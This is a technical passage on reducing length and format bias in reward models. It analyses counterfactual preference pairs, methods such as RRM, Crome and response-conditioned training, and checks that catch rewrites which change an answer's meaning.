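Natural pairs of answers rarely differ only in format. Zhang and colleagues illustrate list bias with a request for five countries that start with S. The preferred answer opens with "Sure", introduces the list and puts each country on a numbered line. The other gives five names separated by commas. Besides layout, the answers differ in length, tone and which countries they name.

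A two-by-two design separates format from length by using four versions of one answer.

| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 23 words | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. Higher up it boils at a lower temperature, because the air pressure is lower. | • At sea level: water boils at 100 degrees Celsius. • Higher up: it boils at a lower temperature, because the air pressure is lower. |
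| Long, 47 words | At sea level, the temperature at which water boils is 100 degrees Celsius. Higher up, on the other hand, the temperature at which water boils is lower than it is at sea level, and the reason for this is that the air pressure higher up is lower. | • At sea level: the temperature at which water boils is 100 degrees Celsius. • Higher up, on the other hand: the temperature at which water boils is lower than it is at sea level, and the reason for this is that the air pressure higher up is lower. |

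Suppose a reward model gives the short prose 1.0, the long prose 1.1, the short list 1.4 and the long list 2.0. Then

effect of format = ½ × [(1.4 − 1.0) + (2.0 − 1.1)] = 0.65

effect of length = ½ × [(1.1 − 1.0) + (2.0 − 1.4)] = 0.35.

Comparing only the short prose with the long list would show a difference of 1.0, but not how much of it came from length and how much from format. The design also shows whether the two effects depend on each other. Here they do, since the list adds 0.4 to the short answer and 0.9 to the long one. That need not be a fault, because long prose can be harder to read than a long list, but human votes on the same versions would have to confirm it.

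Four versions make six possible pairs. Two differ only in length, two only in format, and two in both. Training should use the first four pairs, because the last two mix the effects of length and format, which the design is meant to separate.

Length should be a count of words here, because the asterisks around bold text add characters even when the words are the same.

Headings, bold text and emoji each need a separate comparison. A rewriter asked for "more structure" may add headings, bold text and bullets together, making it impossible to tell which one raised the reward model's score. Testing all combinations of length, lists, headings, bold and emoji would require 32 versions of every answer. Varying length and one format at a time requires fewer. A program can remove bold markers without changing a word, but turning a list into prose usually takes a rewriter, because the sentences need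 connecting words that the list lacks.

### When the list should win

Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% preference for the formatted version as ideal, but people preferred lists in roughly 90% of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Those prompts were one-sentence questions, and the rate could be quite different for other requests.

A list is easier to follow when the reader must carry out steps in order or compare several items. Prose is better for an argument in which each point depends on the one before, since words such as "because" and "unless" are part of the argument. A list would also look odd in a letter of condolence.

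A reward model has to learn this from the prompt. Let *list* be 1 for an answer in list form and 0 otherwise, and let *request* be 1 if the prompt calls for a list. A simple score is

r = a × quality + f × list + g × list × request.

The bonus for a list is then f on ordinary prompts and f + g on prompts that call for one. If f is 0.6, g is 0.2, and training on losing lists lowers f by 0.9 without changing g, the bonus becomes −0.3 on ordinary prompts and −0.1 on prompts that call for a list. The model now penalizes lists even when the user asked for one. To prevent this, the data also needs prompts on which the list wins.

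Bharadwaj and colleagues collected a label that could help. Their GPT-4o instruction asks whether the prompt calls for a list, explicitly or implicitly, before asking whether each answer is one. They describe selecting pairs by the format of the answers, and do not say whether they also used the label for the prompt. For content-fixed pairs, it could set the winner like this:

| Prompt | List against prose with the same content |
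|---|---|
| List five countries that start with S. | List wins |
| How do I change a bicycle tyre? | Share of human votes, probably in favour of the list |
| Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain? | Share of human votes, or a tie if there are none |
| Write a note of condolence to a colleague. | Prose wins |

The explicit requests are easy to label. The middle rows need a sample of human votes, since a language model judge may share the format bias.

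Each kind of prompt also needs pairs in which content determines the better answer. If someone asks for a list of countries that start with S, five correct names separated by commas should beat a neat list that includes Austria. For the condolence note, a kind message with a stray bullet point should beat polished prose that gets the name of the deceased wrong. Without such pairs, the reward model could learn to match the format to the prompt and give too little weight to content.

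## Augmenting with swapped prompts, quality edits and length instructions

Padding or reformatting an answer works only if a language model can do it without changing the meaning. Three other methods avoid that requirement. Liu et al. pair prompts with answers written for other prompts. Srivastava et al. edit qualities that ought to matter, such as accuracy. Cai et al. leave the answer alone and add a length instruction to the prompt. All three methods made reward models more accurate, but Cai et al. provide the most direct evidence on length because they tested their models on the same content at several lengths.

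### Swapped prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM (robust reward model), starts from a causal graph with two possible routes to the label:

prompt and both answers → fit to the prompt → label

both answers → artefacts → label.

Artefacts are features that depend only on the answers, such as length, bold text or a stock opening. The aim is a reward model without the graph's last arrow, so that two answers which serve the prompt equally well tie whatever their lengths. This means artefacts and label should be independent given the fit. Liu and colleagues add a second condition, that the two should be independent given both answers. But length is a fixed function of the answers, so the second condition holds even if annotators reward length, and only the first rules out length bias.

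They build the pairs by shuffling the dataset twice, which gives each prompt the answers to two other prompts as well as its own. For example, the prompt "At what temperature does water boil?" might have the short answer as chosen and the version with the wrong fact as rejected. The shuffles might add the chosen and rejected answers to "How do I change a bicycle tyre?" and "Why do cats purr?". The six answers make 15 pairs, 14 of which are new.

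| New pairs under the boiling-water prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer against each answer about tyres or cats | 4 | Short answer wins |
| Answer with the wrong fact against each answer about tyres or cats | 4 | Answer with the wrong fact wins |
| Answers about tyres or cats against each other | 6 | Tie |

Swapping prompts requires no annotator or rewriter. If the question is about boiling water, a wrong answer about boiling water is preferred to a correct one about cats because it is at least on the right subject. Singhal and colleagues tried one of these combinations in their random pairing, where a rejected answer is preferred to a chosen answer to an unrelated prompt.

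The eight pairs with a winner also balance length. Half the winners and half the losers are answers that annotators originally chose, so the longer answer should win about half the time across the dataset. In the length-only model, where the longer answer won 700 of 1,000 original pairs, adding 8,000 such pairs lowers the length bonus b from 0.85 to ln(4700/4300) = 0.09. Adding the 6,000 ties as well lowers it only slightly further, to 0.05.

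That calculation overstates the effect on a model that can use the prompt. Once the model can identify which answer is on topic, it predicts the label almost perfectly, so the slope of the loss with respect to b is close to zero. The pairs therefore correct length bias mainly while the model is still using length instead of the prompt.

### Filtering and results

Many of the new pairs are too easy to be worth training on. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, then used it to judge a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where the predicted probability missed the target by at least 20 percentage points. These were pairs where the model gave the on-topic answer at most an 80% chance of winning, and ties where it gave one of the answers at least a 70% chance.

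They started with 700,000 pairs and finished with 2.4 million, so they kept about a third of the pairs they judged. If the ordinary model favoured length, its mistakes would include many pairs in which a long off-topic answer scored above a short relevant one. Keeping those pairs would favour shorter chosen answers in the data. The chosen answers in the final data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the filter may have added a mild length penalty on top of the balancing.

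The reward model was based on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. It read both answers together and predicted which was better, instead of scoring each one separately. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average rose by only 1.2 points.

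Liu and colleagues then compared policies on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4's answers. To train the DPO policies, they used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
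| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM's answers were 29% to 42% shorter than those from the ordinary reward model, and they won more often even without the length adjustment. ODIN's answers were shorter still but won less often without the adjustment. This is good evidence that RRM did more than teach the policy to write shorter answers.

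The labels can be harmful where a preference should hold for every prompt. Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the rejected answer explains how. Under these rules, that answer is labelled better than a harmless one about cats. A safe and an unsafe answer are labelled equally good if both are off topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest screening the newly preferred answers with a safety model.

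Accuracy on safety questions still rose from 78.5% to 83.9% in their main experiment. But when Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on a different dataset with the same base model, safety accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.7% in the version that reads both answers together, and rose from 69.3% to 73.1% in the version that scores them separately. A developer would have to check the effect on safety for their own dataset.

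### Whether neutrality carries over to relevant answers

A tie between two irrelevant answers trains the model to ignore length when neither answer fits the prompt. It need not have the same effect on two relevant answers. Let *on* be 1 for an answer that fits the prompt and 0 for one that does not, and suppose

r = c × on + (b₀ + b₁ × on) × length.

The loss on the ties depends only on b₀ and is smallest when b₀ is zero. The loss on the original pairs depends on b₀ + b₁, which comes to 0.85 in the length-only example. The model can satisfy both by setting b₀ to 0 and b₁ to 0.85. With a large c to handle the pairs in which one answer is on topic, it fits all the data and keeps its whole length bias when comparing on-topic answers. If b₁ were fixed at zero, the model could not separate the cases, and b₀ would end up at 0.11 after 6,000 ties.

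Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the augmented data removes the arrow from artefacts to label, because such an arrow would contradict the labels on the added pairs. The proof doesn't rule out a model that treats relevant and irrelevant answers differently. The original pairs are also still in the training data, with whatever length preference the annotators had.

Cai et al. replaced the prompts in a test set with random or empty ones and found that ordinary reward models still preferred the same answer in over 85% of cases. The shortcut therefore starts out as nearly the same preference under any prompt, so training on ties between irrelevant answers can reduce it. But the rest of RRM's data trains the model to detect relevance, which is what it needs to treat relevant and irrelevant answers differently.

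RRM's ablation doesn't show whether the ties reduce length bias. Leaving them out changed the average length of the policy's answers by one character, but the other pairs had already balanced length, so there may have been little bias left for the ties to remove.

A different experiment gives some evidence of carry-over from the full mixture. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then inserted the same phrase at random into candidates for best-of-N. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. Every candidate was a response to its own prompt, so the neutrality must have extended to relevant answers, though the ties may not be the cause. A direct test would score the short and padded answers about boiling water under their own prompt and under the one about tyres. If the skew rate fell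 only under the tyre prompt, the ties would have failed to reduce the bias among relevant answers.

### Editing the qualities that matter

In Crome (causally robust reward modeling), Srivastava and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. This model, which they call the oracle, also rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. They then place two answers under an unrelated prompt and label the pair a tie.

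| Prompt | Pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil? | Short answer and the version with the wrong fact | Short answer wins |
| At what temperature does water boil? | Short answer with the drop per 300 metres added, and the short answer | Fuller answer wins |
| How do I change a bicycle tyre? | The fuller answer and the short answer | Tie |

Developers don't have to list the spurious attributes, or even notice them. The fuller answer is longer, and it might also have more numbers or a more technical tone. Any such differences also appear between the tied answers, where the content is of no use to the person asking. By contrast, the recipe that Bharadwaj and colleagues used can correct a bias only after someone has identified it.

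The ties are necessary because improving an answer often lengthens it. Suppose the better version is longer in 800 of 1,000 edited pairs. Adding these pairs to the 1,000 original pairs in the length-only example raises b from 0.85 to 1.10. Repeating all 2,000 pairs as ties under unrelated prompts lowers b to 0.51. This drop assumes that neutrality learned under unrelated prompts carries over to relevant answers, a weakness Crome's ties share with RRM's.

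The method assumes that the true reward depends only on the prompt and the attributes the oracle identifies. If the oracle lists thoroughness as an attribute and treats extra words as evidence of it, the edited pairs will train the reward model to favour length. The edited pairs also won't train the model to favour concision if people value it but the oracle leaves it out.

Srivastava and colleagues support the approach with a theorem about an idealised model, in which attributes are either present or absent. One factor in the error bound is

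√(log(k + ℓ) / m),

where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of edited examples. With ten causal attributes, doubling the spurious ones from 1,000 to 2,000 increases this factor by only about 5%, so a long list of unknown shortcuts should do little harm. However, the theorem also assumes that spurious attributes are never consequences of causal ones. Adding a useful fact makes an answer longer, so length violates the assumption. Srivastava and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that edits to content can change spurious attributes, and they give this as a reason for using the ties.

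### What Crome's tests measured

The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by a language model.

| Version | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Scores each answer separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Reads both together, with a smaller oracle for Crome | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

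Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions it did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons across different base models.

Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters test questions and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% from the RewardBench level, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Applying those drops to the averages in the first row gives about 70% for Crome and 65% for RRM. Roughly three-quarters of that gap comes from Crome's higher accuracy before any alteration, so the gain in robustness was small.

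In best-of-N tests on RewardBench's prompts, GPT-4 compared the responses selected by Crome and RRM. With four candidates, it preferred Crome's selection in 28.0% of comparisons and RRM's in 14.1%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. More candidates led to fewer ties, but Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases.

With the smaller oracle, Gemma-3-27B-IT, the lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, which suggests that the oracle's knowledge matters a good deal. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters more, but a 27-billion-parameter oracle can still pass on knowledge to a reward model a third of its size.

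The comparison between kinds of tie is more directly relevant to length. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the best RewardBench average. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties under the original prompt, where the oracle had rewritten the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. This is what one would expect if neutrality carried over only partly from irrelevant answers to relevant ones. But ties under the original prompt again require a faithful rewrite.

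### Holding the answer fixed and changing the prompt

A reward model that ignores length can't tell whether an answer respects a word limit, and neither can one that simply favours longer answers. Cai et al. trained ordinary reward models on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-ranked conversations. One of them scored the chosen answer higher 96% of the time when it was at least 100 words longer than the rejected one, but only 9% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter. The percentages suggest that the shorter group had only about 11 pairs. When two equally good answers differed only in whether they met a stated word limit, the ordinary models chose correctly 49% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

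The response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model addresses both problems by comparing two prompts for one answer. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Let x₁ be the prompt with a length instruction that the chosen answer violates, and x₂ the prompt with one that the rejected answer satisfies. The two comparisons are

r(x, chosen) > r(x₁, chosen)

r(x₂, rejected) > r(x, rejected).

In the boiling-water example, both answers have 23 words.

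| Answer | Prompt that should give the higher score | Prompt that should give the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer (chosen) | The question alone | "Answer the following instruction using 50 words or more", then the question |
| Answer with the wrong fact (rejected) | "Answer the following instruction using 50 words or less", then the question | The question alone |

The loss has the familiar form, with λ setting the balance between the two kinds of pair:

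loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ × log sigmoid(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected)).

The labels come from a word count, and no language model has to generate any text. The original preference pairs stay in the training data because none of the new pairs includes both a good answer and a bad one.

Length alone cannot predict these labels, since the same 23-word answer appears as both chosen and rejected. The model has to compare the answer's length with the limit in the prompt, so it learns that length matters when the prompt sets a limit.

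It is less obvious why this should weaken a preference for longer responses when the prompt doesn't mention length. In the simple linear score, the length term is the same on both sides of each new pair and cancels, so these pairs don't change b. Cai et al. suggest that a model that detects length explicitly will rely on it less as an implicit cue. That is plausible for a neural network, but it doesn't follow from the formula, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

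Both kinds of comparison are necessary. A model trained only on violated instructions can succeed by lowering the score whenever the prompt contains a length instruction, and one trained only on satisfied instructions can succeed by always raising it. When Cai et al. left out either kind, accuracy on the word-limit test fell to between 33% and 46%, which is worse than guessing.

Even the full design has a confound, because violated instructions always accompany chosen answers and satisfied instructions always accompany rejected ones. A model could fit the pairs by learning that a length instruction makes good answers worse and bad answers better. The word-limit test largely rules this out, because the model must pick the compliant answer from two equally good ones. Pairing both chosen and rejected answers with both satisfied and violated instructions would remove the confound entirely.

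### Results on length bias and length instructions

Although their training method needs no rewriter, Cai et al. used GPT-4o to build their main evaluation. To measure quality separately from length, they had it rewrite each test pair twice, so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A reward model that scored answers only by length would get 50%. Twenty volunteers judged samples of these pairs and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time.

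*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) introduced an earlier method, LIFT, which adds a length instruction to the prompt and compares two different answers. If only one answer follows the instruction, it is preferred, even if it was originally the worse answer. Cai et al. extended LIFT to minimum lengths and used this version, LIFT-plus, as a comparison.

| Base model | Quality: ordinary | Quality: ODIN | Quality: response-conditioned | Word limit: ordinary | Word limit: LIFT-plus | Word limit: response-conditioned |
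|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 51.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 49.0% | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Response-conditioned training improved quality accuracy by 11 to 17 points, and models trained this way followed word limits about as well as LIFT-plus. Training on variants of LIFT's data did not bring the same benefit. Quality accuracy rose in six of the twelve runs and fell in the other six, although Cai et al. describe the overall effect as a decline.

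They also rewrote chosen answers at three lengths without changing the meaning. The ordinary reward models' scores rose with length, while the response-conditioned models' scores stayed nearly flat. This is the most direct evidence that the preference for length had weakened when the prompt didn't ask for it.

Another test varied the word limit for a pair in which the shorter answer was better. Suppose the answers have 23 and 53 words. Neither complies with a limit of 10 words and both comply with a limit of 100, so only quality should separate their scores at those limits. At a limit of 30, only the shorter answer complies, so it should gain an extra advantage. As the limit increased, the gap between the response-conditioned model's scores rose and then returned to its starting level. LIFT-plus's gap did not return to its starting level, so the instruction kept affecting its scores even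 when both answers complied.

The difference was much greater in policies. Cai et al. adapted DPO to the same comparisons and tested policies on prompts with a maximum length. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, the LIFT-plus policy averaged about seven words per response. It met the limit 99% of the time but won 0.25% of comparisons against the starting model. The response-conditioned policy averaged 119 words, met the limit 95% of the time and won 65% of comparisons.

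With PPO and ordinary prompts, a policy trained on the 7-billion-parameter response-conditioned reward model won 49.3% of comparisons against its starting model and averaged 277 words. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 40.3% and averaged 597 words, and the one trained with ODIN won 45.0% and averaged 336 words. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with instructions to value concision, so part of the advantage may reflect the shorter answers.

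Numerical limits express only a small part of what people want from length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that the preferred length depends on the query and adjusts the influence of length accordingly. The prompt "Explain how a bicycle gear works to someone who has never seen one" needs a longer answer but contains no numerical limit, so counting words can't supply the label.

The same design could apply to format. The short prose answer about boiling water should score lower if the prompt also asks for a bulleted list, and a program could check for the bullets. Cai et al. say their approach could in theory extend to other instructions, but their experiments cover only length.

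### Comparing the pairs

| Pairs | Held fixed | Source of the label | Rewriter needed? | Confounds they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, relevant against irrelevant | Prompt | Which prompt each answer came with | No | Length, format and other features of the answer, while the model still neglects the prompt |
| RRM, two irrelevant answers | Prompt, which neither answer fits | Rule: tie | No | The same features, but perhaps only in irrelevant answers |
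| Crome, quality edits | Prompt and, as far as possible, all but one quality | Direction of the edit, then a check | Yes | None directly, and they can strengthen length bias |
| Crome, ties | Unrelated prompt | Rule: tie | Only for the edited answers | Whatever changed along with the content, but perhaps only in irrelevant answers |
| Response-conditioned | Answer | Word count against the stated limit | No | Length when the prompt specifies it, and unrequested length bias only indirectly |

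## When a rewrite changes the meaning

A content-fixed pair depends on the rewrite preserving the original answer's meaning. If a language model drops a warning while shortening an answer, labeling the pair a tie teaches the reward model to ignore the warning. These errors are easy to miss because the rewritten text usually reads well and the label is based on the instruction given to the rewriter, not on what it wrote.

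### How an edit goes wrong

Shortening a response tends to remove conditions, caveats, steps and sources, because a sentence still reads smoothly without them. When lengthening a response, a rewriter that runs out of filler may add claims, hedges or praise for the user. Reformatting splits sentences, which can remove connecting words such as "because" or lose the order of steps.

| Edit | Original | Rewrite | Error |
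|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, shortened | Keep taking the tablets unless you develop a rash. If you do, stop and call your doctor. | Keep taking the tablets. | A patient with a rash gets the opposite advice. |
| Medicine, lengthened | Take one tablet with water. | Take one tablet with a full glass of water, ideally after breakfast. | The advice about food is new and may be wrong for this drug. |
| Code, as a list | Stash your uncommitted changes, then run git reset --hard. | • Run git reset --hard. • Stash your uncommitted changes. | Anyone who follows the list from the top loses the changes before saving them. |
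| Mathematics, shortened | If x² = 3x, then either x = 0, or we can divide by x and get x = 3. | If x² = 3x, divide by x to get x = 3. | One of the two solutions is missing. |

In the first example, removing the "unless" clause makes no difference to most patients, so a quick reader could easily judge the two versions equivalent. Labeling the pair a tie trains the reward model to give the warning no value, and labeling the longer version as worse trains it to penalize the warning.

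### Faulty edits in published work

The longer answer about exercise from Bharadwaj and colleagues adds "30 minutes daily" and a remark about cortisol, but it also weakens the original claim. The original states that exercise improves health, while the rewrite says only that people "may experience" the benefits. In their sample list pair, "Exercise benefits include" becomes "The benefits of exercise are", which makes three examples look like a complete list. This change matters little for exercise, but it would matter for a list of drug interactions.

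Kim and colleagues print rewrites of an answer about a singer's albums. The table shows how four of them changed the text.

| Edit | Intended effect | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Same meaning | "You're right" became "You're absolutely right", with a remark that the singer's long career is fascinating |
| Redundant sentence | Same meaning | The rewrite added that his sales show "enduring popularity and influence" |
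| Elaboration | Different content, trained as worse | The rewrite named two hit songs and added "enduring influence and popularity" |
| Figurative to literal, or the reverse | Different content, trained as worse | The singer, still active in the original, had retired |

Two edits add nearly the same new claim, though one was meant to preserve the content and the other to make it worse. Naming the songs arguably improves the answer, but the reward model learns to score that version lower. The invented retirement should get a lower score, but it has nothing to do with figurative language.

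The template for removing necessary details has a similar problem. Its example describes a smartphone released "after a series of delays and extensive testing", and the rewrite mentions only "thorough evaluation". The rewrite keeps the release date, camera and processor, so it is closer to a paraphrase than to a damaged answer.

The samples from Reber and colleagues include smaller shifts in meaning. A forum answer claimed that aluminium foil "will definitely keep" things from heating in the sun, which became "can keep" after GPT-4o lengthened and shortened the answer. In another answer, "I don't think any have" became "few have". GPT-4o also tended to answer questions it was supposed to rewrite, until the researchers told it not to. In one sample from a sentiment test, the original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", but the rewrite explained the service.

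### What the wrong label teaches

Suppose each of 1,000 ordinary pairs has two answers of equal length, one of which is one unit more informative. If annotators choose the more informative answer 90% of the time, the reward model's weight on informativeness is a = ln(900/100) = 2.20.

We then add 1,000 pairs whose two versions supposedly have the same content, and label them as ties. In some pairs, the longer version actually contains one more unit of information. These faulty ties lower a and push b, the weight on length, below zero. For the last column of the table, we instead add 1,000 equal-length edits labelled worse than their originals, though some are one unit better.

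| Faulty share of added pairs | Ties: a | Ties: b | Edits labelled worse: a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 0 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 1.86 | −0.15 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 1.66 | −0.30 | 1.73 |
| 30% | 1.55 | −0.44 | 1.39 |

With 20% faulty ties, the model gives the more informative of two equally long answers an 84% chance of winning, down from 90%. If that answer is also one unit longer, its chance falls to 80%. The edits in the last column raise a, the weight on information, when their labels are more reliable than the annotators' choices. If more than 10% of those labels are wrong, a ends up lower than it would be without the edits.

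A rewriter that makes the same mistake repeatedly can do much more damage to one kind of content than its overall error rate suggests. Suppose caveats decide only 50 of the ordinary pairs, and the answer with the caveat wins 45 of them. The weight on caveats is then ln(45/5) = 2.20. If the rewriter drops a caveat in 200 of the added ties, each side gains 100 wins and the weight falls to ln(145/105) = 0.32, ignoring length. The model's predicted chance that the answer with the caveat wins falls from 90% to 58%.

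### Automatic checks

The check that takes the least compute compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. Their cosine similarity is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) required a similarity of at least 0.7 for three kinds of automatic change, including converting text to speech and back. In the paper's example of the speech conversion, "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Dolphin in Shark".

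Embeddings are good at detecting a change of topic, but they can miss a one-word change that reverses an answer. The short answer about boiling water differs from the one with the wrong fact by only one word in 23. The padded answer is correct but has 53 words and a different opening. A similarity threshold could easily accept the answer with the wrong fact and reject the padded one.

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. The check has to run in both directions.

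| Change | Does the rewrite follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful padding | Yes | Yes |
| Fact dropped | Yes | No |
| Fact added | No | Yes |
| Warning about the rash dropped | No | No |

Long answers may have to go through the model one sentence at a time, which can hide errors in the links between sentences. In the code example, both commands in the list also appear in the original, so each would pass if checked separately, even though their order is wrong.

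Another check breaks both versions into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and compares the lists. The short and padded answers about boiling water contain the same three claims: water boils at 100 degrees at sea level, it boils at a lower temperature higher up, and lower air pressure is the reason. Each claim has to keep its conditions and degree of certainty. If "keep taking the tablets" and "unless you develop a rash" are listed as separate claims, the two versions can seem to give the same advice when they don't. The order of steps also needs its own claim, such as "stash before resetting".

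Comparing the claims in the two versions also shows how to repair a faulty pair. If the longer version adds a correct and useful fact, a developer can delete the fact, or keep it and label the longer version as preferred.

A separate language model can also judge whether the meaning has changed. It should come from a different family than the rewriter, because a related model might make the same mistakes when judging. If the judge lists every difference instead of answering yes or no, a person can check its answer. Suppose 10% of rewrites are faulty, and the judge rejects 80% of those and 5% of the good ones. Of all the original rewrites, 2% are faulty ones that pass and 85.5% are good ones that pass, so the faulty share of what remains is 2 / 87.5, or 2.3%. However, if the judge rejects long or technical answers more often, the remaining pairs will over-represent simple questions.

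The reward model's scores can give a rough warning that a rewrite changed the meaning. Reber and colleagues reasoned that if a rewriter changed only one attribute, reversing the change with a second rewrite should restore the original distribution of scores. In a test on sentiment, the second rewrite did not restore it. But correcting spelling can also shift the scores without changing the meaning, and the scores won't reveal a lost caveat if caveats already don't affect them.

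Code and mathematics allow stricter checks. A developer can run the program in both versions, or substitute the solutions back into the equation and confirm that none is missing.

### Why a 99% pass rate proves little

The meaning filter that Kim and colleagues used kept about 472,000 of 474,000 content-fixed variants and 466,000 of 471,000 length-fixed ones. These high rates are weak evidence of careful rewriting, because the filter learned from labels that assumed the rewriter had followed instructions. Every content-fixed edit was labeled as having the same meaning, including the one that added the claim about enduring popularity, and every length-fixed edit was labeled as having a different meaning. The researchers also appear to have trained the filter on the same roughly 945,000 variants that it then screened, holding out only 5% for validation.

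A high pass rate shows that the filter could usually identify which kind of edit had produced a text. Length alone may have been enough, since only the content-fixed edits were meant to change it. If the filter compared each variant with its original, the difference in length could have separated the two kinds of edit almost perfectly.

Kim and colleagues also truncated the filter's input, which contained the prompt and both answers, to 512 tokens. In long pairs, this could remove a caveat near the end.

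### A human audit

Carefully reading a few hundred pairs would give better evidence than the filter's pass rate. The audit could go as follows for each type of edit.

1. Draw 300 pairs at random from those that passed the automatic checks.
2. Mix in 30 pairs with planted errors, such as a deleted "unless", an added fact or two swapped steps.
3. Have two people independently list every claim, condition and step that appears in only one version, without telling them which is the original. Medical, code and mathematics pairs need readers who know the subject.
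4. Have a third person settle disagreements, then count the faulty pairs among the 300.
5. Compare the upper bound on the error rate with a limit chosen in advance. If it is too high, correct the instruction and draw a new sample.

If a share p of all pairs is faulty, the chance of finding no faulty pairs in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If the sample contains faulty pairs, the exact binomial calculation gives a higher bound.

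| Faulty pairs among 300 | Observed rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 30 | 10% | 13.3% |

These bounds assume that the readers find every error. If they catch only 24 of the 30 planted errors (80%), the 2.6% bound should be divided by 0.8, which raises it to about 3.2%. This correction is rough because 30 errors is a small sample and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

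Each type of edit needs its own sample. If elaborations go wrong a third of the time and paraphrases almost never do, an average over all types could hide the problem with elaborations. Long answers should also be checked separately, because shortening them is more likely to remove something.

### The rewriter's fingerprint

A rewrite that preserves the meaning can still introduce bias into the training data. Language models often produce stock openings, tidy punctuation and phrases like "it is worth noting". If the rewritten answer is the rejected one in every added pair, the reward model can predict the label from these patterns.

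In the length data from Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o had rewritten the losing answer in all 1,000 pairs, with no ordinary pairs to offset this. The reward models could therefore have learned to penalize GPT-4o's style as well as length. That would not explain the drop in length skew, because both answers in each test pair were GPT-4o rewrites, so a style penalty would lower both scores. For the same reason, the test couldn't detect such a penalty. It might show up during policy training if the policy writes like GPT-4o.

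The data from Kim and colleagues has a milder imbalance. The rewrite loses in all the length-fixed pairs, which make up about half the data. In the flipped pairs, shortened rewrites lose and lengthened ones win. If those two groups are the same size, the rewrite loses in about 76% of all pairs. Whether a response is a rewrite would then be a stronger cue than length was in any of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues examined.

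Wu and colleagues found a similar marker in RewardBench. In its mathematics questions, the right answer always has its result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong answer always gives it under an "Answer" heading. This difference probably reflects where the two sets of answers came from. When the researchers swapped the formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. The right answers' scores dropped and the wrong answers' scores rose, so the reward models had been relying partly on the format.

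There are three main remedies for a fingerprint.

- **Rewrite both answers.** The rewriter pads one answer and paraphrases the other at its original length, so its style appears on both sides. The drawback is a second chance to change the meaning. If each rewrite goes wrong 10% of the time, independently, 19% of pairs will contain at least one error.
- **Let rewrites win as often as they lose.** For every padded answer that loses, the developer adds a pair in which a paraphrase of the chosen answer beats the original rejected one. Rewriting then no longer predicts the label.
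- **Use several rewriters and instructions.** This prevents one model's favourite filler from marking every padded answer. It does not help if all the rewriters' answers lose, since language models share many habits.

To test whether the reward model has learned to penalize the rewriter's style, a developer can have the rewriter paraphrase new answers without changing their length, then count how often the reward model scores the original higher. If that rate rises from 50% before training to 70% afterwards, the model probably has. People should also compare a sample, because the paraphrases may actually be worse.

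### How reward models respond to harmless changes

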